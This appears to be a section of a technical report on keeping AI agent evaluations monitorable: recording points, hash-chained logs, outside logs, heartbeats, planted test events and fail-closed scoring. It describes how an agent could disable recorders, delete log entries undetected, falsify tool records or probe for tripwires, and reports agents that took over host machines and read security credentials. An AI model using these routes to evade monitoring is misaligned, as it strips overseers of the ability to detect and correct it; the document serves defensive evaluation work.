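### What an agent would have to compromise

The choice of recording point determines how much control an agent needs before it can stop the recording.

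| Recording point | What it can record | What an agent would have to compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the sandbox | Messages, tool calls, local files | The recorder's process or files, perhaps with the permissions it already has |
| In the host kernel, beneath a container | Processes, files, connections | The kernel that the container shares with the host |
| Outside the virtual machine | Disk contents, network traffic, calls to the model | The software that isolates the virtual machine, or the host itself |
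| On the network | Connections and amounts of data | A separate machine, or the restrictions that force traffic past it |

Pirch and colleagues' monitor falls between the first two rows. It follows individual processes, so it has to run in the virtual machine's own kernel, where an agent with full control of the machine could disable it. This was a reasonable choice for testing everyday agents, but it is less reasonable for testing agents trained to break into computers.

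Another drawback of a recorder inside the sandbox, according to Aonzo and colleagues, is that the agent can detect it from files and lists of running processes and may then behave differently.

Agents can sometimes reach the host kernel too. On 9 July 2026, two of OpenAI's agents took control of the machines that hosted their sandboxes. They could then have interfered with a recorder on those machines, while a network log on another machine would have kept running. UK AISI's alarm also came from network monitoring. But a separate machine is independent only if its logins are separate too, and by 19 July OpenAI's agents had read login details for the sensors of the company's security tool.

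A network log misses anything that stays on the machine, and it shows little about the purpose of a permitted connection. Evaluators therefore need kernel telemetry for detail and a network log as the independent channel. They should send both to another system as events occur. An agent that takes over the host at 3 p.m. can still stop the recording, but it can't remove the earlier entries.

### A log with four entries

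Someone may still alter a log after it has left the agent's machine. A tamper-evident log makes later changes or deletions detectable, usually by chaining hashes. Each entry stores

h(i) = H(h(i−1), m(i))

where m(i) is the content of the entry, h(i−1) is the previous entry's hash, and H is the function that calculates the new hash. Real logs use a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same hash.

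In a small example, a number stands for each event. H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the event's number and keeps the last two digits of the result. The chain starts from h(0) = 0.

| Entry | Event | m(i) | Calculation | h(i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent opens the task files | 12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2 | The agent contacts a forbidden address | 45 | 7 × 12 + 45 = 129 | 29 |
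| 3 | The agent runs its program | 80 | 7 × 29 + 80 = 283 | 83 |
| 4 | The agent submits its answer | 40 | 7 × 83 + 40 = 621 | 21 |

The pipeline then copies the latest hash, 21, and the number of entries to a separate system.

Suppose an intruder changes entry 2 to a permitted address, whose number is 46. An auditor who recalculates the entry's hash gets 7 × 12 + 46 = 130, or 30, but the log contains 29. If the intruder deletes entry 2 instead, entry 3 follows entry 1, and its hash should be 7 × 12 + 80 = 164, or 64, but the log contains 83.

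A more careful intruder would also recalculate the later hashes. The chain would then read 12, 30, 90, 70, and every entry would match its neighbour. But the copy on the separate system would still be 21, so the auditor would know that something had changed. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that authorises agents' actions, acknowledges that only an outside copy exposes a complete rewrite of its own chain.

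Deleting entries from the end of the log is even easier, because the intruder does not have to recalculate any hashes. Without entry 4, the log contains the hashes 12, 29 and 83, which are all correct. The auditor can detect the deletion from the outside copy of the last hash, 21, or from the count of four entries. If the last outside copy dated from entry 3, the auditor could not detect the deletion.

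Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, found the same weakness in a log of 10,000 entries. They edited or deleted an entry at each of ten positions. Each entry in their format stores only the hash of the previous one, so the chain detected the change at nine positions but not at the end of the log.

The interval between copies of the hash determines how much of the log an intruder can remove unnoticed. If the agent produces one event a second and the pipeline copies the hash every 100 events, up to about 100 seconds of activity are unprotected.

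Extra copies of a log don't help if an entry was false when it was first written. Suppose the recorder writes 46 for the forbidden connection. The chain is then 12, 30, 90, 70 from the beginning, the outside copy is 70, and every check passes. The checks also pass if the recorder never writes entry 2.

### A second record from outside the harness

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a real harness, the coding tool aider, and made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified all 28 records.

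Dai and colleagues detected all 28 with a second log kept outside the harness. Every call to the model passed through a relay that stored the request and the reply, and another recorder listed the processes started and files changed. A program then compared this log with the harness's record to find events missing from that record and entries that had been invented or altered.

In a stricter test, Dai and colleagues fixed the rules for the comparison before the runs. They altered one item in each of 66 records, and the program found 64 of the alterations. It reported no invented text in the 84 unaltered records, but in 15 of them it found tool calls that the SWE-agent harness itself had left out. In an earlier test on different records, the best AI reader recognised about half of the altered copies, and a human panel recognised 37 per cent.

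Each harness needs its own rules, which take some adjustment. In another test, the exemptions that Dai and colleagues specified in advance left 37 false alarms in 115 unaltered records. Exemptions they added after reading the records reduced this to one. They also gave a model the rules and asked it to get false text past the comparison. The model succeeded in all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the same record. A small repair then stopped this method from working.

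The comparison is harder when false output reaches the harness before anyone records it, as with the tool records that OpenAI's agents falsified. Dai and colleagues tested a similar case by changing a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the harness received it, so the log of model calls also contained the false result. But the process log contained the exit code, a number with which a program reports success or failure, and the exit code exposed all 11 false results. Because the program itself produces the exit code, it is good evidence only if the agent cannot alter that program.

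Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, distinguish a log's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed its entries, from its completeness, meaning that every event has an entry. If the claim is that an agent never contacted an outside address during a test, one authentic entry for such a connection refutes it, even if half the log is missing. To support the claim, evaluators need evidence that the recorder covered every connection. Without that evidence or a refuting entry, the claim is undecidable. Zhao and colleagues recommend settling the rule, the period, the necessary records and who writes them before anyone looks at the evidence.

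### From Schneier and Kelsey to agent logs

Hash-chained logs long predate AI agents. In 1999, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described a log for a machine that an attacker might later take over. The machine protects each entry with a secret key, calculates the next key from it, and then erases the old key. An intruder who takes over the machine at noon finds only the current key and cannot forge the morning's entries. But as Bindschaedler and colleagues stress, entries the machine writes after the takeover cannot be trusted.

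In 2009, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach made tamper-evident logs faster to check by arranging the hashes in a tree. Checking one entry in a simple chain of a million can require recalculating up to a million hashes, while a tree requires about 20. Certificate Transparency, the public record of website security certificates, uses such a tree. *NovaFabric* (2026), which traces this history, applies the same methods to agents by signing the complete record of a session, timestamping it through a trusted service, and adding it to a hash tree.

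Few agent frameworks use independent recording or tamper-evident logs. Dai and colleagues examined 16 frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, and one of these added a checksum. Zhao and colleagues discuss a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force that would require tamper-evident audit records, but it creates no legal duty.

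Someone also has to hold the outside copy of the hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log under the operator's own control still requires trusting the operator. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their hashes on a public blockchain, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. They consider this worthwhile when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on an intermediary in advance. A developer and a contractor like Irregular know each other before the test begins, so they could send each other their latest hashes instead.

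### Remote attestation

Evaluators may also want proof that the recorder is running the right software. With remote attestation, a processor uses a key built into the hardware to sign a report of what it has loaded, and an outsider compares the report with the expected values.

A report made at startup doesn't cover what happens to the system afterwards. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines evidence about the hardware, the installed software and the running system. The draft, led by the US research organisation MITRE, recommends checking the running system every 60 seconds by default.

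The evaluator still has to trust the chip maker and sometimes the cloud provider. The draft also acknowledges that basic kernel checks can miss some changes to a running system, and that monitors of processes and connections can't detect data hidden in permitted traffic.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest attesting the gateway through which an agent makes its tool calls. An outsider could then check that nobody had replaced it with a version that skips log entries. They have not built this, and it would not cover actions that bypass the gateway. For most evaluators, moving the log to a separate machine with separate logins seems a better use of the first week.

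### What to keep for investigators

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. The investigation at OpenAI illustrates why each is needed.

The activity logs should include the agent's reasoning and the exact time of every action. Wijk and colleagues had to estimate most of these times.

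System documentation covers the model version, system prompt, harness code and sandbox settings. Investigators may also need to rerun the same model, which Wijk and colleagues could not do.

Ezell and colleagues' examples for tools include permissions, outdated software and access limits. They also describe a coding agent that fails to fix a fault because its harness does not pass on all the error messages. Without a record of what the harness passed on, investigators could blame the model.

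Restoring a snapshot in Pirch and colleagues' test bench makes the next test reproducible, but it also erases what the agent left on the machine. If a run has raised an alarm, crashed or left an incomplete record, evaluators should copy the disk before restoring the snapshot, much as OpenAI's responders preserved the old Artifactory storage.

Logs have to be kept long enough to investigate attacks that are discovered late. Anthropic found the earliest known attacks in Irregular's tests 12 to 16 weeks after they happened, so a rule that deleted logs after 90 days could have destroyed the evidence. The law offers little guidance on this. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. But Zhao and colleagues point out that it does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

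### Storage, privacy and speed

Hash chaining takes very little time. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of about 48 microseconds per event for their full system. That adds about 0.08 seconds to a run of 1,700 events, roughly the number of messages in an average UK AISI run.

Kernel monitoring increases running times. AgentSight added 2.9 per cent on average, and AgentLoupe added between 4.5 and 8 per cent, depending on the task. Each figure comes from only three to five runs per task, so small differences between the tools mean little.

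Storage depends mostly on what the entries contain. Bindschaedler and colleagues' log needed 512 bytes per event. If each of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed had 1,700 events:

141,006 × 1,700 × 512 bytes ≈ 123 gigabytes

That would fit on an ordinary laptop, but the events in their experiment were short, and real tool outputs can be far longer. Dai and colleagues give a more useful guide. Their outside log had to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked, but it took up 2.78 times as much space because two harnesses rewrote their whole record at every step and the log kept each version.

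Privacy is a more serious drawback. Both kernel tools read the agent's messages to its model in unencrypted form, so their logs can contain passwords and personal data. An agent looking for logins could find them there. Pirch and colleagues therefore recommend recording selectively and restricting who can read the logs.

Encryption lets evaluators share part of a log. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and read nothing else. The auditor can still check the chain because it contains only hashes of the events. The protection fails if a court or regulator obtains the key for a whole batch, because anyone with that key can calculate the key to every event in the batch.

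*aiAuthZ* uses the same separation to delete old data. After the retention period, it erases the encrypted contents but keeps the hashes and decisions, so the chain remains valid. An investigator could still prove that the system had allowed a particular action, but could no longer read the contents that explain it. Evaluators should therefore start the retention period only after someone has reviewed the run.

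## Heartbeats, planted events and fail-closed scoring

A crashed monitor and a working monitor with nothing to report look the same to the people who rely on them, because neither raises an alarm. In August 2003, electricity operators in Ohio assumed conditions were normal because their broken alarm system was silent, and the failure contributed to a huge blackout in North America.

### The blackout of August 2003

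The operators worked for FirstEnergy, whose control-room software turned readings from the power grid into alarms. According to the official report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the alarm software stalled on a single alarm shortly after 14:14. New data piled up behind it and overflowed its buffers. The main server failed at 14:41. A backup server took over its programs, including the stalled one, and failed 13 minutes later.

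The servers paged the IT staff automatically, and by 15:08 the staff had restarted the main server. Startup checks showed that all the expected programs were running, including the alarm program, but it was still frozen. The staff did not ask the operators whether their alarms had come back, and the operators did not know they had lost them. Charts in the control room kept scrolling with a flat line at the last valid reading, and there is no sign that anyone noticed.

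Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and failed. An operator told the IT staff about the alarm problem at 15:42. The blackout left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. A working alarm would not have kept the lines from touching the trees, but it would have given the operators a chance to act before the failures spread. FirstEnergy had no system to warn the operators when the alarms failed, though it could have had one.

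### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a regular signal whose absence shows that a component has stopped working. For example, a monitor could send one every minute to a separate machine. That machine has to raise the alarm when the signals stop, because a crashed monitor can't.

Evaluators have to decide how many missing heartbeats to tolerate. Suppose the network loses 1 per cent of them at random. There are 1,440 minutes in a day, so a receiver that reacts to every missing heartbeat would raise about 14 false alarms a day. If it waits for three in a row:

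1,440 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.0014 false alarms a day, or one in about two years

The wait delays a real alarm by only two minutes. Networks tend to lose signals in bursts, so in practice false alarms would be more common than this.

A heartbeat can also give false reassurance. If it shows only that a program is running, it is no better than FirstEnergy's startup checks. A more useful design sends the heartbeat only after the monitor finishes reading a short test record, so a monitor stuck on a transcript stops sending heartbeats. The heartbeat can also include the age of the oldest unread transcript, which would reveal a monitor that still works but is falling behind.

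Each stage of a monitor needs its own heartbeat. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. If the classifiers failed silently, the investigators would have nothing to examine, and the outage would look the same as a period without worrying activity.

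### Sequence numbers and matching counts

Heartbeats show whether a recorder is working, but not whether all its entries arrived. To make missing entries detectable, the recorder can number them. If a log server receives entries 5,208, 5,209 and 5,211, entry 5,210 is missing. Numbering alone does not reveal a loss at the end of the log, so the heartbeat should include the latest entry's number.

Test runs need numbers too, and evaluators should assign them before the agent starts so that a run that leaves no file still appears on the list. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends labelling each log as a debugging run, a development run or a final test. Evaluators should also assign these labels before the run starts, because otherwise they could label an embarrassing final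 test as a debugging run.

An event that never reached the recorder has no number, so evaluators also need to compare counts from two channels. Suppose the harness records 1,700 calls to the model and a separate relay counts 1,712. The evaluators can withhold a pass without knowing what the other twelve calls contained. Comparing counts is much simpler than comparing the full contents of two logs, as Dai and colleagues did, but it can't detect a false entry that leaves the total unchanged.

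Two channels can also give an estimate of what both missed. Suppose the harness records 900 outside connections, the network log records 800, and 750 appear in both. The harness therefore caught 750 of the 800 connections in the network log. If it caught the same share of all connections:

total connections ≈ 900 × 800 / 750 = 960

The two logs together contain 950 different connections, and an estimated ten or so are missing from both. The estimate uses capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that the channels miss connections independently. If some connections are hard for both channels to detect, the true number missing is higher.

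Someone also has to act when two records differ. At 14:32 on the day of the blackout, a neighbouring company phoned FirstEnergy about a line that had briefly failed. FirstEnergy had no alarm or log entry for it, and the operator dismissed the report as wrong or irrelevant. The regional grid coordinator also received alarms about FirstEnergy's equipment but missed them, partly because its staff had to look up which line each one referred to. Evaluators should treat both records as suspect until someone has explained the difference.

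### Planted test events

A planted test event is a harmless imitation of bad behaviour that evaluators insert to check that the monitor still detects it. For example, they could copy an old transcript, add a made-up connection to a forbidden address, and put the altered copy in the monitor's queue. The monitor passes only if the alert reaches someone who can stop the run. At OpenAI in June 2026, a security tool raised an alert and responders traced it to the right evaluation, but the run continued.

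Suppose evaluators plant 60 events and the monitor catches them all. If its true miss rate is m, the probability of this result is (1 − m)⁶⁰. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

| Events planted | Events missed | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
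| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |

These limits apply only to events like the planted ones. If the 60 events consist of ten each of six kinds, the miss rate for any one kind could still be as high as 26 per cent. Sixty events planted on a Monday morning don't test whether the monitor works on Sunday night. If evaluators spread them at random over a month, they have about a 95 per cent chance of discovering a monitor that was down for 36 hours.

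Real misbehaviour may be harder to spot than the events evaluators plant, especially if the agent is trying to hide it, so a monitor could catch all 60 planted events and still miss most real ones. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends using synthetic examples for rare behaviour and also reviewing a sample of transcripts that the scanner did not flag. Evaluators need the sample as well as the planted events because only the sample contains real behaviour.

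Planted events are particularly good at finding a monitor that is running but no longer works. Dubois and colleagues built a model-based scanner to find refusals in hacking tests, and it sometimes continued the hacking test instead of grading it. Other scanners refuse to analyse a transcript. A simple heartbeat would continue in both cases. Dubois and colleagues also advise revalidating the whole scanner whenever its model changes, which is a good time to plant a new set of events.

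The agent should not be able to see the planted events. Aonzo and colleagues warn that agents may probe their environment for hidden tripwires, so it is safer to add the events to the monitor's input than to the sandbox. The staff on duty shouldn't know about them in advance either, or the test will measure how they respond when they expect an alarm. Someone else must keep a list of the planted events and check alarms against it, because any alarm that doesn't match one may be real. If each planted event takes ten minutes to handle, 60 of them take up ten hours of staff time.

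### No pass without a complete record

Under fail-closed scoring, a run passes only if its record is complete. Evaluators have to define "complete" before the test. A reasonable definition is that the transcript covers the run from the first instruction to the end without gaps, the heartbeats never stopped, the counts match, and the monitor returned a verdict. If any of these conditions is not met, the run is undetermined, unless the surviving record already shows misconduct, in which case it fails.

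*From Evidence to Action* follows part of this rule by never treating an unscored run as a refusal or as a correct decision not to act. This matters in safety tests, where doing nothing is often the right answer and a crashed run can look like an agent that did nothing.

A safety evaluator should also keep the kind of runs that Buchanan and colleagues filtered out as infrastructure failures, because an agent may work for hours before producing a result and can misbehave at any point.

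Where possible, a scorer should fail closed on individual runs and let the rest of the evaluation continue. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* notes that a single malformed answer can crash a scorer and leave an incomplete record of the tasks. Its scorer marks the answer as wrong, lists the faulty fields and continues. This also prevents an agent from halting a safety test by submitting nonsense.

### A rule for lost runs

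Evaluators should set a limit on the share of lost runs before they start. If they choose it afterwards, they already know which limit would let the agent pass. The following rule uses a limit of 5 per cent for a test of 1,000 runs in which the agent may misbehave in at most ten.

| Lost runs | What the evaluators do |
|---|---|
| So few that the agent would pass even if all were bad | Count them all as bad and pass the agent |
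| More than that, but no more than 50 | Examine a random sample through an independent channel |
| More than 50 | Give no result, repair the pipeline and repeat the whole test |

Suppose there is one bad run among the complete ones and 30 runs are lost. The agent should fail if at least ten of the lost runs were bad. If exactly ten were, the probability that a random sample of seven contains none of them is:

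(20/30) × (19/29) × … × (14/24) ≈ 3.8%

If the evaluators accept a 5 per cent risk of missing this, seven clean runs are enough. If any of the seven is bad, they should examine all 30, which would take about five hours at ten minutes each.

The 5 per cent limit is a judgement call, though Anthropic's error rates under looser resource limits suggest that a well-run pipeline can meet it. The limit should also apply within each group of tasks, because losing 50 runs matters more if they all come from the 100 riskiest runs.

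The evaluators should then publish how many runs were lost and why. Liu and colleagues do this for eight of their agents. Besides the 768 runs they scored, they list 108 that infrastructure faults cancelled, 18 with infrastructure runtime errors, four that ended in an unclear error and four with no valid result from the scorer. They chose which runs to include by completion time and status, never by score. This prevents them from picking the best results, but it does not remove the bias that lost runs cause.

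In their guide's worked example, Dubois and colleagues remove empty and incomplete runs before the analysis. They let each analyst decide whether to exclude such runs, estimate the missing values or use the incomplete data. In a safety test, analysts should read the incomplete runs first.

### Recovering from an outage

When monitoring fails, the evaluators should pause the agents and copy the evidence before anyone resets a machine. A restart erases memory and the list of running processes, so the copy should include both as well as the disk. OpenAI's responders took a similar precaution in July by keeping the old server's storage.

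It is sensible to treat the outage as a possible attack until someone finds the cause. Aonzo and colleagues point out that malware sometimes crashes or stalls when it detects that someone is analysing it. They do not measure whether agents do the same, and most outages will have ordinary causes, as FirstEnergy's did. A deadline keeps this precaution manageable. For example, if the engineers cannot explain the outage within an hour, security staff take over and the agents stay paused.

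The engineers should also set aside whatever the monitor was reading when it failed. If a backup monitor starts with the transcript that stopped the main one, it could fail the same way FirstEnergy's backup server did.

The agents should restart only when the monitors work. FirstEnergy's IT staff checked that the programs were running, but one test alarm would have shown them that the operators were still receiving no alarms. Evaluators can plant an event after each repair and keep the agents paused until the alert reaches the person on duty.

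After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could access the internet. It then restarted work in stages, restoring a more limited way of running code and deciding for each workload whether it could resume. In mid-August, many workloads had yet to meet the new security requirements, and OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

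Evaluators have an advantage over grid operators here because they can pause their agents, unless an agent has already started something outside the sandbox. FirstEnergy's staff could not pause the grid. They considered a full restart of the control system but decided against it, because the grid was already precarious and they would have had even less information until the restart finished.

### Drills

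The best way to find out whether people would notice a failed monitor is to switch one off without telling them. Evaluators can use replayed transcripts or a simple scripted agent during the test, so that nothing dangerous runs unobserved. They should also try freezing the monitor while it still appears to be running, as happened in 2003, and cutting the connection between the monitor and the phone of the person on duty.

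A drill should measure how long people take to notice that the monitor is off, and whether they copy the evidence before restarting. It should also count the runs that the pipeline passes while the monitor is off; there should be none. Drills are better at finding faults than at proving there are none, because even ten successful drills in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent.

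Published results of such drills are hard to find. OpenAI is investing in automated tests that attack the boundaries of its research environment, but its August account gives no results. Those tests would mainly show whether an agent can escape, but evaluators also need to know whether anyone would notice.

The closest empirical work introduced faults into agents' environments, not into monitors. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. The agents often coped well with failures such as timeouts and malformed responses, but small changes in the wording of a task could make them fail. Coping with faults helps users, but it also means that evaluators can't rely on an outage to stop an agent, which may keep working after the monitor has failed.

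### What published guidance covers

The main US document is NIST AI 800-2, which CAISI released as a draft in January 2026. It is voluntary and covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft includes practices for tracking results and debugging, and suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for individual test items as well as averages. It describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers also want benchmarks to let evaluators introduce faults deliberately and measure how agents respond.

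The international network's guidance, published in July, builds on this draft. It recommends keeping full logs of both the tested model and the model that judges it, and reading the transcripts of failed runs. It also recommends starting with small runs to check that the software captures logs correctly. This check is useful, but it will not detect later failures, such as a disk that fills up days afterward.

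The network's guidance mainly covers simpler tests than those in the 2026 incidents. It excludes agent evaluations from its scope, although it says many of its practices apply to them. It sets no limit on lost runs and does not discuss heartbeats or drills. Guidance on monitoring AI systems after release is no further along. Kahra, Steed and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, describe best practices for such monitoring as nascent. For now, evaluators have to write most of these rules themselves.

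### False stops and deliberate ones

A pipeline that stops whenever a check fails will sometimes stop when nothing is wrong. Suppose it has 20 components, and each causes a false stop once every 100 days. The pipeline then stops every five days on average. If each stop takes an hour to resolve, the evaluators lose less than 1 per cent of their time, which is a small loss in return for knowing that the monitors were working.

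Delays matter much more when deadlines are short. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours for an evaluation, so one six-hour investigation would use 8 to 13 per cent of the time. The evaluators would then be under pressure to waive the rule, and the people waiting for the result would probably support them. Someone who is not responsible for meeting the deadline should decide on waivers, and the published result should list any that are granted.

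An attacker who cannot get a false pass may try to delay the evaluation instead. Using a separate monitor for each test limits the damage. Evaluators can also run a harmless scripted agent on the same pipeline to learn how often the pipeline stops for ordinary reasons. Suppose it stops ten times in 500 runs with the scripted agent and 30 times in 500 runs with the agent under test. If the underlying rates were the same, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about once in 800 comparisons.

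A capable agent may run longer and use more memory than a simple script, so the gap would not prove misconduct. The evaluators could raise the memory and time limits and run both agents again. If the tested agent still causes far more stops, its result should stay undetermined until they find out why.
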